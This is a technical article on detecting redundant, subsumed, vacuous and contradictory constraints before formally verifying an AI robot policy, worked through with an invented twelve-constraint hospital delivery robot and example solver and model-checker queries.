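# Detecting redundant, subsumed and vacuously satisfied constraints before verifying an AI policy

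## What redundant, subsumed and vacuous constraints are

In formal verification, a constraint is redundant if it follows from the other constraints in its set, so any system that meets the rest also meets it. A constraint passes vacuously if it holds but some part of it made no difference to the result, usually because the situation it describes never came up. Both are old problems in software specification. They arise in AI when engineers have to verify one trained system against many constraints, possibly hundreds, written by different people. A hospital delivery robot, for example, may have to meet requirements from patients, nurses, an insurer, a regulator and the fire officer, each written without consulting the others.

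The engineers verify the robot's *policy*, the rule or trained network that chooses its actions. *Policy* here does not refer to the hospital's written policies.

### The policy, the world model and the verifier

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats a policy as a deep neural network that maps the state of a system to an action. In its example, a robot takes in laser distance readings and the direction of its goal, and the network chooses between forward, left and right. One requirement is that the network never chooses forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, even if the readings contain noise up to some bound. This requirement concerns a single decision, and a tool can check it by analysing the network alone. Most of what people want from a robot concerns longer stretches of time, where the surroundings matter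 because each action changes what the robot meets next. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety requirement because errors add up.

So the check also needs a *world model*, a formal description of how the environment can respond to the policy's actions. Together, the policy and world model determine the possible *runs*, each a sequence of states and actions. A *constraint* is one formal requirement on those runs. A *party* is a person or group that submits a constraint meant to protect its interests. The *verifier* takes the policy, world model and constraint and tries to prove that every run satisfies the constraint. If it finds a run that does not, it returns that run as a *counterexample*. A *model checker* is a verifier that does this for a formal model and a formula. A *solver* handles the simpler question of whether a logical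 formula can be true.

Testing gives less than this. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores recorded runs of a robot policy, whose internals nobody can inspect, against timed safety requirements written by a regulator. It used 100 runs for a policy that plays a racing game. The scores show how badly those runs broke the requirements, but they don't cover any other runs.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known plan for doing more, a family of approaches called *guaranteed safe AI*. Each approach combines a world model, a safety specification that describes acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. By the paper's calculation, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably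 meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1/10,000, that bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps.

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the policy against all of them. For example, a patient in a corridor may or may not step in front of the robot, and the policy has to work in both cases.

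The proposal allows more than one specification. Its examples include a household robot and a self-driving car, whose specification could be a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. Under the proposal, the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. If engineers follow that recommendation, they end up with many constraints from people with different interests.

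Dalrymple went on to direct a programme on this agenda at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes the programme's shift from building specialised AI systems to building a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged a timely international consensus on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. But the same document gives a reason to care more about the quality of constraints. Ammann argues that as AI agents take over the work of finding proofs, people still have to trust, and therefore audit, the specifications and the assumptions around them.

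### Always, eventually and within t seconds

A constraint on runs has to say when things must happen, and ordinary logic has no words for that. Temporal logic adds a few.

*Always* means in every state of the run from now on. The constraint "Always: speed at most 1.2 m/s" fails if the robot reaches 1.3 m/s even for a moment.

*Eventually* means "in at least one state, now or later". "Eventually: the parcel is at the ward" is true of a run where the parcel arrives after nine hours.

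*Within t seconds* is "eventually" with a deadline. The nine-hour delivery satisfies "eventually" but fails "within 600 seconds". Sakano and colleagues write their robot requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, which has all of these operators. Its name for "always" is "globally", and its operators take time bounds.

The operators can be nested, as in "always (alarm → stopped within 10 seconds)". This formula requires that whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is at a standstill at some moment within the next ten seconds. It does not require the robot to remain stopped, so a fire officer who wants that has to add a further requirement.

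Deadlines also change what evidence is needed to show a violation. An eleven-second recording can show that the robot missed a ten-second deadline, but no finite recording can show that it violated an "eventually" requirement, because the response might still come. To show that, a verifier has to produce an infinite run without the response, in practice one that enters a loop.

The arrow in the formula means "if … then", and the part before it is the *trigger*, the situation in which the constraint applies. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used a language model and a solver to audit 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, and they note that most safety requirements have this conditional form. An if-then statement is false only when the trigger holds and the response does not, so it is true whenever the trigger is false.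 This convention makes "always" usable with conditions, since an alarm rule should not fail on a day without alarms, but it also makes vacuous passes possible.

### Subsumed, redundant, vacuous, contradictory

A constraint is *subsumed* if one other constraint alone implies it. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, give an example of two requirements that differ only in their deadlines. Whenever a signal y holds, one requires a quantity x to be at 5 or more after at most 3 time units, and the other allows 5 time units. Every run that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one, so the longer one rules out no additional runs. The reverse is not true, since a run in which x first reaches 5 after 4 time units meets only the longer deadline.

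A constraint is *redundant* if the other constraints in its set together imply it. In symbols, with R for the whole set and r for the constraint, R \ {r} ⊨ r, meaning that every run that satisfies all the other constraints in R also satisfies r. Subsumption is the simplest case, and there are others. The next example uses three rules for a factory press.

- If the guard is open, the press is stationary.
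- If the press is stationary, the brake is on.
- If the guard is open, the brake is on.

The constraint that links the guard to the brake is redundant because it follows from the two above it combined, though not from either alone. Comparing constraints in pairs would miss this, so Henkel and colleagues built an analysis that tests each constraint against all the others at once.

Whether a constraint is redundant depends on the other constraints in the set. If two parties submit the same sentence, each copy is redundant because of the other, but deleting both removes the requirement. The safe approach is to reduce the set to an *irredundant subset*, which implies every constraint in the full set but would no longer do so if any of its members were removed. There may be several such subsets, and they may keep different parties' wording.

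In the standard example of a *vacuous pass*, given in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), a specification requires that a grant eventually follow every request. A model checker reports success for a system in which nobody ever sends a request. A *witness* would show that the pass is not vacuous. It is a run that satisfies the constraint and exercises every part of it, which here means a run with a request in it. The cause is usually a trigger that never occurs, but a pass is vacuous whenever some part of the formula could change without changing the verdict.

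A trigger may never occur because it is logically impossible, like a number that is both above 10 and below 5. The world model may also exclude it for every policy, or the policy under test may never bring it about. In that last case, a constraint that passes now can fail after the next round of training. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) makes a related distinction between vacuity that can be found from the formula alone and vacuity that appears only when the formula is checked against a model of the system.

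Redundancy depends on a constraint's relation to the other constraints, so an engineer can look for it before any policy exists. A vacuous pass of the request-and-grant kind depends on how the constraint relates to one policy in one world model. A redundant rule may still apply a thousand times a day, and a rule that passes vacuously may be the only one in the set on its subject.

A requirement can be both redundant and vacuous. In the hemodialysis audit, Hall and Eiers found 2 redundant requirements among the 64, one of which applies when venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another requirement demands that venous pressure stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The background facts alone allow the pressure to fall below the limit, but the second requirement rules this out, so the first never applies. Hall and Eiers treat such a finding as a reason for an engineer to investigate,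 and leave the verdict open. That seems right, because a real machine may violate the second requirement, and the first would then apply.

A set of constraints is *contradictory* if no run satisfies all of them, whereas a redundant constraint excludes no run that the others allow. A set can have both faults. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) gives five formulas, of which the fourth conflicts with the first three and the fifth follows from the first two. The order of the checks matters because everything follows from a contradiction. A redundancy check on a contradictory set will therefore flag every constraint whose removal leaves the contradiction in place, including essential ones.

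Conditional constraints can also conflict without contradicting each other in this strict sense. Suppose one party requires the brake to be on whenever the guard is open, and another requires it to be off whenever the guard is open. A run in which the guard stays shut satisfies both, so a solver that checks whether all the constraints can be true together will report that the set is consistent. But no compliant system can ever open the guard, and every other rule triggered by an open guard passes vacuously.

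### A delivery robot with twelve constraints

The following constraints are invented, but such a party might plausibly ask for what is in each row. They apply to a robot that carries meals, linen and drugs through a hospital.

| | Party | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Patients | a person is near | speed is at most 0.5 m/s |
| C2 | Insurer | a person is near | speed is at most 0.8 m/s |
| C3 | Manufacturer | (no trigger) | speed is at most 1.2 m/s |
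| C4 | Nurses | nobody is near | speed is at most 1.0 m/s |
| C5 | Fire officer | the alarm sounds | the robot stops within 10 s |
| C6 | Building manager | the alarm sounds | the robot stops within 5 s |
| C7 | Pharmacy | the robot is carrying drugs | it is locked |
| C8 | Regulator | the robot is unlocked | it is not carrying drugs |
| C9 | Disability group | a wheelchair is at the lift | the robot eventually gives way |
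| C10 | Intensive-care staff | it is night and the robot is in intensive care | it is quiet |
| C11 | Ward staff | there is a request | eventually (served or request) |
| C12 | Visitors | speed is above 1.0 m/s and the robot is stopped | it sounds its horn |

Each row applies at all times, so C1 in full is "always (person near → speed at most 0.5 m/s)". Some of the twelve constraints are redundant and some can pass vacuously. A careful reader will spot a few of these by eye, which is a reasonable method for twelve rows but not for three hundred, where one clause may follow from four others on different pages.

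### How such constraints get into a set

The simplest reason for redundancy is that each party wants its own clause. An insurer will want its own speed limit even if another party's constraint already includes one, because it cannot control what that party later agrees to. Henkel and colleagues list regulation, and stakeholders who want to see their own specification covered, among the causes of intentional redundancy. They do not consider this kind of redundancy a defect, but it has to be known so that someone can manage it when the requirements change.

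People also commonly copy text when writing requirements. *Can Clone Detection Support Quality Assessments of Requirements Specifications?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck et al., 2010) searched 28 industrial requirements documents for repeated passages, which made up 13.6% of a document on average. Two documents had none, and another had more than 70%. These were specifications for business software, cars and similar products, so the average is not an estimate for AI constraints. It also excludes repetition in different words.

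A duplicate constraint can be a sign that another constraint is missing. Suppose an engineer writes a rule for the robot's left door, copies it to make the rule for the right door, and forgets to change the name. The left door now has two identical rules and the right door has none. Henkel and colleagues cite an analysis of industrial projects that found copy-and-paste errors and confused variables like this, which left specifications both redundant and incomplete. Deleting such a duplicate without checking where it came from removes the evidence that a rule is missing.

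Different vocabularies produce duplicates too. The pharmacy describes its requirements in terms of what the robot carries, and a building manager in terms of doors and alarms, so neither will necessarily recognise its own requirement in the other's wording. The problem persists after translation into logic. If one formula uses "person near" and another uses "zone occupied", and nothing connects the two terms, a solver cannot derive one formula from the other and will miss the redundancy. Hall and Eiers dealt with this by fixing a common list of 85 variables before they translated any requirement into logic.

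Triggers that never occur have some causes of their own. In a large system, whoever wrote a clause may not know that its precondition is impossible, and Henkel and colleagues attribute this kind of vacuity to the size of the systems people specify. Another party's constraint may also exclude the situation, as in the venous pressure example. The trained policy can be a cause too. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy influences which states it later encounters, so it can comply with a rule about a place by staying out of that place. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the party wrote the rule.

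### What they cost

The most obvious problem with a redundant constraint is the time spent verifying it. Verifying even a single decision by a typical neural network is NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case. Temporal constraints are harder. The standard method turns the formula into an automaton, which tracks whether a run still complies with the formula, and combines it with the model of the policy in its environment. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system, which puts formal verification out of reach for many long-horizon problems. A verifier that checks a redundant constraint does all this work for an answer that the other constraints already determine. A redundancy check compares only the formulas and doesn't involve the network, so it will usually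 take much less computation.

Redundancy at least does not mislead anyone at the time of the test. If the other constraints hold, the redundant one holds too, and the party that asked for it has the protection. Dropping the redundant constraint can cause problems later. Suppose the factory drops the rule that an open guard means the brake is on, since the other two rules imply it. A year later, someone relaxes one of those two, the rule that a stationary press has its brake on. Nothing in the set now ties the guard to the brake, and the party that asked for the dropped rule may never hear of the change.

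A vacuous pass is misleading as soon as it is reported. A verifier returns a counterexample when a constraint fails, but *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* notes that most model checkers provide no witness when a constraint holds, so the party that submitted it learns only that it passed. The pass may even result from a modelling error. If whoever built the world model forgot that alarms can sound, C5 and C6 hold for every policy, including one that ignores alarms. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* likewise points out that when a modelling error removes requests, the satisfied specification can hide the error.

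Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with constraints on AI policies, but there are figures for ordinary programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 automatically generated program specifications that a verifier had accepted, and found that 25.7% did not describe what the program does. Among one generator's accepted specifications that included a claim about the program's output, 90.7% had a precondition that rejects every valid input, so the claim never applied. The verifier's report looked the same in all of these cases, and a fire officer setting demands for a robot would have no more information than that. The rates may not carry over to the officer's demands, which differ from program specifications.

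## Writing constraints formally and testing each one alone

Before engineers can compare constraints, they have to write each one as a formula and check that it rules something out. Two of the delivery robot's twelve constraints, C11 from the ward staff and C12 from the visitors, rule out nothing. A solver can prove this almost instantly, without a policy or a world model, as long as someone has defined the terms they use.

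### Vocabulary, definitions and sources

The engineer starts by making a single list of variables for all the parties. The twelve constraints need fourteen variables, of which one is a number for the robot's speed and thirteen are yes-or-no variables such as *person near*, *alarm*, *locked* and *request*. Making the list reveals disagreements that are hard to see when the constraints are written as sentences. If the patients count somebody as near at two metres and the insurer at three, the engineer needs a separate variable for each distance, plus a statement that anyone within two metres is also within three.

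Statements like that are the *definitions*. They hold at every moment of every run, and the solver gets them together with each constraint. The robot needs at least these:

- *Stopped* means that speed is zero.
- Speed is never negative.
- *Unlocked* means not locked, and *nobody near* means that *person near* is false.

If a definition is missing, the solver can miss problems, as in the earlier example of "person near" and "zone occupied". Definitions that are too strong cause false alarms. For example, if someone adds the fact that the motors cannot exceed 1.2 m/s to the definitions, C3, the manufacturer's limit of 1.2 m/s, looks impossible to violate, even though it holds only because of the motors. Facts of this kind belong in the world model. If the definitions contradict each other, the solver will report that no run can violate any constraint, so it's worth checking first that they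 can all be true together.

Numbers need extra care if the tool handles only yes-or-no variables. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos give the example of a specification that mentions both "speed above 100" and "speed above 80". A tool that replaces these with two unrelated letters will allow a moment when the speed is above 100 but not above 80. They fix this by dividing the range into bands that don't overlap, so that "above 80" becomes "above 100, or above 80 and at most 100". The robot's constraints and definitions compare speed with 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. Five unrelated letters would have 32 combinations of true and false, of which only six are possible. In general, the number of bands can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. An SMT solver doesn't need this rewriting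 because it can reason about arithmetic directly.

Each formula also needs a record of the party it came from, the original sentence and the definitions that the translator relied on. Otherwise, when a test finds a fault in C12, nobody knows whom to ask. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) generates such records automatically. The system checks AI agents' actions on websites, such as deleting data, against rules that a language model extracts from regulations and company handbooks. For each rule, it stores definitions of the terms, the conditions under which the rule applies, the requirement itself and a reference to the source document. The model then translates the requirement into temporal logic.

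### Searching for repeated text

Searching the text for duplicates takes little effort and can be done before any constraint is translated. Juergens and colleagues ran such a search on 28 specifications with a total of 8,667 pages. Their program dropped common words such as "a" and "how", reduced the rest to their stems, and looked for any sequence of at least 20 words that occurred more than once. On average, these repeated passages made up 13.6% of a specification. The program found 2,631 groups of them, including a passage about roles in contracts that appeared 42 times.

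In one specification, only 2% of the raw hits were real, because hundreds of the others were page footers. The researchers spent an average of ten minutes per specification writing filters, and afterward about 99% of the hits were real.

A search like this finds copied text, but it can't show that one constraint follows from another. None of the robot's twelve constraints is 20 words long, so the program would miss even a word-for-word copy of a single row. Lowering the threshold would bring up pairs like C1 and C4, which are nearly the same sentence. But C1 applies when a person is near and C4 when nobody is, so neither can replace the other. Small differences can also be deliberate. In a specification for car multimedia, Juergens and colleagues found two matching descriptions, except that one ended with an extra sentence saying that a parameter was not available. Only the specification's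 writers could have said whether the other description should have included it too.

Language models can match requirements that use different words, and Chen and colleagues use one to merge rules. Their system groups rules whose conditions have similar meanings, as measured by a text-embedding model, and asks GPT-4o to merge any redundant rules within each group. It alternates this with asking GPT-4o to make vague rules more concrete, until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Human experts may then review the result.

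Two constraints can have similar meanings without one implying the other. C1 and C4 would probably end up in the same group, and the model would then judge whether to keep them as two rules. To prove that a merged rule can replace the originals, a solver would have to show that the merged rule implies each of them, but the merging step includes no such query. The system uses formal verification later, to check the agent's actions. The finished system identified 90.1% of violated rules on the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, but that figure doesn't separate merging errors from other errors. I would use text search and model-based grouping only to suggest which constraints to compare.

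### Two questions for a solver

Let D stand for the definitions, φ for the constraint and p for its trigger. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Two tests need nothing else:

| Test | Query | What "unsatisfiable" means |
|---|---|---|
| Violation test | D ∧ ¬φ | no run can violate the constraint |
| Trigger test | D ∧ eventually p | the trigger can never be true |

When a query is satisfiable, the solver returns an example. For C1, it might return a moment when a person is near and the speed is 0.6 m/s, which violates the constraint and makes its trigger true. A formula that no run can violate is a *tautology*. Running D ∧ φ as well is sensible, since a constraint that no run can satisfy is just as surely a mistake. Rozier and Vardi (2011) trace the need for such checks on temporal formulas to model checking, where vacuity checking came first.

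C12 requires the robot to sound its horn if its speed is above 1.0 m/s and it is stopped. This trigger concerns a single moment, so an SMT solver can test it without any temporal logic. In the standard input language for these solvers, the query is:

```
(declare-const speed Real)
(declare-const stopped Bool)
(assert (= stopped (= speed 0.0)))    ; definition
(assert (and (> speed 1.0) stopped))  ; trigger of C12
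(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsat", because a stopped robot has speed zero and zero is not above 1.0. Without the definition of "stopped", it would return "sat", with an example such as a stopped robot moving at 2 m/s. The finding also depends on the definition being right. If the visitors take "stopped" to mean that the motor is off, a robot rolling down a ramp at 1.1 m/s can count as stopped, and it is reasonable to require a horn. A report on C12 should therefore name the definition it relies on. Many solvers can list the assertions they used to reach a contradiction.

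C11 contains "eventually", so its violation test needs a temporal query. Any model checker for temporal logic can run one if the engineer gives it a model that permits every possible run. In the model checker NuSMV, a variable with no rules attached can take any value at any step, so the whole input is:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  request : boolean;
  served  : boolean;
LTLSPEC G (request -> F (served | request))
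```

G means "always", F means "eventually" and the vertical bar means "or". NuSMV reports that the formula is true, which means that every possible run satisfies it, even one in which the robot ignores every request forever. To violate C11, a run would need a moment with a request and, from that moment on, neither service nor a request. This is impossible because there would have to be a request and no request at the same moment.

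This depends on "eventually" including the present. If it excluded the present, a run could violate C11 by containing a request that is made once, then withdrawn and never served. A run in which a request stood unserved forever would still satisfy C11.

C11 passes the trigger test because requests can happen, and its fault is in the response. C12 fails both tests because an impossible trigger makes a simple if-then constraint a tautology. In a case like this, the trigger test only explains the result of the violation test, but in longer constraints it can find faults that the violation test misses. Suppose the visitors had combined C12 with a rule that the robot stays still while its lid is open. A run can violate the combined constraint by moving with the lid open, so the constraint passes the violation test even though the part about the horn has no effect. The engineer should therefore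 run the trigger test on every if-then inside a constraint. The robot's other ten constraints pass both tests.

### What the queries cost

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, a result that *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) credits to Sistla and Clarke. A program can decide this using memory polynomial in the formula's length, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

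Formulas that use fewer kinds of operator are easier to test. By the classification in *Modal Fragments* (2026), the problem is NP-complete for formulas that use only "always" and "eventually", or only "next". Satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic is also NP-complete, and solvers handle it well in practice. Combining "next" with "always" or "eventually" makes the problem PSPACE-complete again. Difficulty also depends on the shape of the formula. In *The Complexity of Clausal Fragments of LTL*, Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues (2013) find fragments that range from PSPACE through NP and polynomial time down to NLOGSPACE, a class of problems that need very little memory.

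Most of the robot's constraints are relatively easy to test. Eight of them (C1 to C4, C7, C8, C10 and C12) consist of "always" followed by a condition on a single moment. One bad moment violates such a constraint, and the definitions also concern single moments, so the solver only has to look for one state. C9 and C11 add "eventually" and stay within the NP-complete fragment.

C5 and C6 have deadlines, and these are harder. Dokhanchi and colleagues work with metric interval temporal logic, which attaches time bounds to the operators. Its satisfiability problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory can grow exponentially. They found a shortcut for some formulas, which is to delete the time bounds and ask a faster LTL tool. Once all negations sit directly on the variables, two rules apply:

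- If the formula uses only "always" and the version without bounds is satisfiable, so is the original.
- If it uses only "eventually" and the version without bounds is unsatisfiable, so is the original.

In eight comparisons, the LTL query was 36 to 333 times as fast, taking about 0.05 seconds rather than 2 to 15. The shortcut doesn't cover the violation test for C5 because that query mixes the "eventually" and "always" operators. It checks for an alarm that eventually sounds and is followed by ten seconds in which the robot is always moving.

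These are worst-case results, and a single constraint is usually short. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of constraints, so three hundred simple if-then constraints need about six hundred small queries.

### Parts of a formula that do nothing

A constraint can pass both tests and still contain a part that makes no difference in any system. In "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is stopped now or within 10 seconds", the words "now or" add nothing, since "within 10 seconds" already includes now. This is called *inherent vacuity*, and an engineer can find it from the formula alone.

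Dokhanchi and colleagues detect parts of a formula that have no effect by altering the formula. Their program first moves all negations onto individual variables. It then replaces one occurrence of a variable, along with its negation if it has one, with "false", and uses a solver to check whether the original formula implies the altered one. The altered formula always implies the original, because in this form replacing a part with "false" can only make a formula harder to satisfy. If the original also implies the altered formula, the two are equivalent and the replaced part had no effect. The program repeats this for every occurrence.

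The checks were run on specifications from a study of a graphical tool for writing timed requirements. The participants were 20 people from a university with little or no experience of requirements and 10 people from industry who had worked with requirements. Each had to express ten sentences about a car, such as "In the first 40 seconds, vehicle speed should always be less than 160." Of the 87 specifications checked, 5 were either tautologies or impossible to satisfy. Another 9 contained a part that followed from the rest of the same specification, and 5 more were inherently vacuous. In total, the checks found a fault in 19 specifications, or 22%.

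One of the tautologies came from a sentence that required the speed to go above 100 within the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. The formula was "eventually, within 30 seconds: (speed above 100 → speed above 100 for the next 20 seconds)". If the speed is ever 100 or less during the 30 seconds, the trigger is false at that moment and the formula is true, so a car that never moves satisfies it. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, the formula is also true, because at any moment in the first 10 seconds the speed stays above 100 for the next 20. The writer should have used "and" instead of the arrow. Someone with a background in formal logic wrote the same formula in a separate online survey, so the mistake is not confined to beginners.

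Another participant's formula required that, at some moment, the speed stay above 100 for 30 seconds and an engine condition hold if the speed was above 80. The "above 80" test is redundant because the speed is already above 100 at that moment. The analysis took 39,645 seconds, about eleven hours, to find this, while four other faulty specifications took between 7 and 126 seconds. An engineer with hundreds of timed constraints would want a time limit on each query and a list of the queries that exceeded it.

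### How often machine-written specifications are trivial

People increasingly use language models to write formal specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 13,716 generated programs with specifications, written for Verus, which verifies Rust code. Each specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program accepts, and a postcondition, which describes what the program guarantees about its output. *VerusEval* checked for preconditions that are always false, which correspond to a trigger that can never occur, and for postconditions that are always true, which correspond to a response that can never fail.

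Verus accepted 7,081 of the programs that were suitable for this analysis, and 104 of those (1.5%) had one of the two faults. Of the accepted programs, 1.4% had a postcondition that is always true and about 0.1% had an impossible precondition. Among 1,774 programs whose proofs failed, 4.6% had a postcondition that is always true.

The rate varied a lot with the generation method. With GPT-4o, 12.6% of the specifications from the AutoVerus workflow had such a postcondition, compared with 0.4% from the StarVerus workflow. Yet Verus accepted more of the AutoVerus programs, 77.0% compared with 73.4%. This is not very surprising, because a postcondition that can't fail is easy to prove. The benchmark's own reference specifications had the problem too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of the 762 as suspicious, and reviewers judged six of those vacuous.

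The 1.5% is a lower bound, since it counts only faults that Verus could prove within the time limit. The rate was much higher in *Spec-Harness*, where most of one generator's accepted specifications with a claim about the output had preconditions that reject every valid input. The generators and the tests were both different. A precondition that requires a person's age to be negative rejects every valid input, but it is logically possible because negative numbers exist. A solver will flag it only if a definition states that ages are not negative. The same applies to constraints on a robot, which is another reason to write the definitions carefully.

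Trivial specifications are also a small part of the problem. Wang and colleagues tested the accepted specifications on concrete inputs and outputs, and 1,672 of them (23.6%) were wrong at least once, about sixteen times the number with a trivial precondition or postcondition.

### Whether the formula matches the sentence

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses list sorting to illustrate the larger problem. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Many outputs violate this requirement, so it is not a tautology. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

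Their tool looks for such mismatches in two steps. One language model translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and another then compares the translation with that requirement. Having read "sort a list" would bias the first model toward interpreting the specification as a description of sorting. When Amster and colleagues let the translating model see the requirement, the share of mismatches the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

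The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, using four formal languages. Some pairs match and others don't. In about a third, the researchers had rewritten the formal text without changing its meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs caught. The tool scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both texts at once scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or between 83.0% and 88.9% when it also had the tool's list of harmless rewrites and typical errors.

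The advantage nearly disappears with a stronger model as the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% in a single call, and the variant of the tool that Amster and colleagues tried with it scored within a point of a single call with the list. The tests also used short programs and mathematical theorems, not constraints on behaviour over time. Still, the method takes little effort and would suit the robot. A blind translation of C12 would read something like "if the robot is moving faster than 1 m/s while standing still, it sounds its horn", and any visitor would question that condition.

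Concrete examples can also reveal mismatches. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write specifications for 110 small programs, given the code, a description and test cases. Of these, 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's. The verifier checked each test case using only the specification, which exposes guarantees that are too weak. For example, one attempted specification for a search program that should return −1 when it finds nothing also allowed any number below −1. The code satisfied it, but the tests failed. To catch specifications that are too strong or accept too many inputs, Faria and colleagues added statements that should not be provable from a correct specification. With these, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications that had differed from the expert's.

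A party can do the same for its own constraint by describing a few runs it wants to forbid and a few it wants to allow. Suppose the translator of C5 swaps its two halves and writes "always (stopped → the alarm sounds within 10 seconds)". A run can violate this formula, the formula's trigger can be true, and every part of it makes a difference, so a solver finds nothing wrong. But if the fire officer has listed a forbidden run in which the alarm sounds and the robot keeps driving, the engineer will see that the formula allows it.

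## Finding constraints implied by the others

C11 and C12 exclude nothing, so the engineer sets them aside, leaving ten of the robot's constraints. Each of these excludes some runs on its own. The engineer next looks for any that exclude no further runs once the others are in place. A solver can find them from the formulas and definitions, again without a policy or a world model. It is better to leave the world model out even if one exists, because if an implication relied on it, deleting the implied constraint would be safe only as long as the world model was right.

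### Checking that the set is consistent

The first query, D ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ … ∧ C10, checks whether any run satisfies all ten constraints at once. In one such run, the robot stands still forever, locked, empty and silent, with no wheelchair at the lift.

Skipping this query can make the results of every later one misleading. Suppose a logistics manager adds a constraint, L, that the speed is always at least 1.5 m/s. L contradicts C3, which limits the speed to 1.2 m/s. If the engineer then asks whether the other constraints imply C9, the rule about wheelchairs, the solver finds that they do, because contradictory constraints imply everything. All ten original constraints look redundant for the same reason, including C3, since L also contradicts C1 and C4 taken together. Only L, the mistaken constraint, doesn't look redundant.

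When the query is unsatisfiable, many solvers can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that already can't hold together. Here the core might be L and C3. Dropping C3 would still leave two contradictions, one between L, C1 and C4 and another between L, C2 and C4. For this reason Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, look for every minimal inconsistent subset. Their program starts with the single constraints and the full set and works inward from both ends. It can skip many combinations because every subset of a consistent set is consistent and every superset of an inconsistent set is inconsistent. In a case study on landing an aeroplane, it found two conflicts among six required behaviours, one between two requirements and the other between three others. Barnat and colleagues dropped one requirement from each conflict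 before checking for redundancy.

A set of constraints can also be consistent only because a trigger never occurs, as with the factory rules that could hold together only if nobody ever opened the guard. Barnat and colleagues give a smaller example. One rule requires a signal that is on to stay on at the next step, and another requires it to be off at the next step. Both hold if the signal never comes on. To catch this, they also require each trigger to occur in at least one run. The query for a trigger p, in the notation used here, is D ∧ C1 ∧ … ∧ C10 ∧ eventually p. Nine of the robot's ten constraints have a trigger, and all nine pass.

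Whether a consistent set can be satisfied may still depend on what the environment does. A set is *realisable* if some strategy can satisfy it whatever the environment does. For the robot, the environment includes people, alarms and wheelchairs. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, ran a realisability check on the requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, to look for inconsistent and underspecified requirements. No policy can guarantee satisfying a consistent set that fails such a check, but the redundancy tests remain valid because only an inconsistent set implies every constraint.

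### Comparing constraints in pairs

Constraint A implies constraint B if D ∧ A ∧ ¬B is unsatisfiable, meaning that no run satisfies A and violates B. When both constraints have the form "always" plus a condition on a single moment, the solver only has to look for one moment that A allows and B forbids. To test whether C1 implies C2, it looks for a moment when a person is near and the speed is both above 0.8 m/s and at most 0.5 m/s. No such moment exists, so C1 subsumes C2. C2 does not imply C1, because C2 allows a speed of 0.6 m/s when a person is near and C1 forbids it.

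C6 subsumes C5 because a robot that stops within 5 seconds of an alarm has also stopped within 10. C7 and C8 imply each other. C7, from the pharmacy, requires the robot to be locked if it is carrying drugs. C8, from the regulator, requires it not to carry drugs if it is unlocked. Because "unlocked" is defined as "not locked", the same runs satisfy both.

Ten constraints make 90 ordered pairs, and these four implications are the only ones that hold. The engineer can rule out most of the other 86 without a solver. A run that satisfies A and violates B refutes the implication from A to B, and a single run can refute many implications at once. The ten runs below refute all 86. Each run violates only the constraints listed for it.

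| Run | Violates |
|---|---|
| Person near, 0.6 m/s | C1 |
| Person near, 0.9 m/s | C1, C2 |
| Person near, 1.3 m/s | C1, C2, C3 |
| Nobody near, 1.1 m/s | C4 |
| Nobody near, 1.3 m/s | C3, C4 |
| Alarm sounds, robot stops after 7 s | C6 |
| Alarm sounds, robot stops after 12 s | C5, C6 |
| Carrying drugs, unlocked | C7, C8 |
| Wheelchair at the lift, robot never gives way | C9 |
| Night, in intensive care, noisy | C10 |

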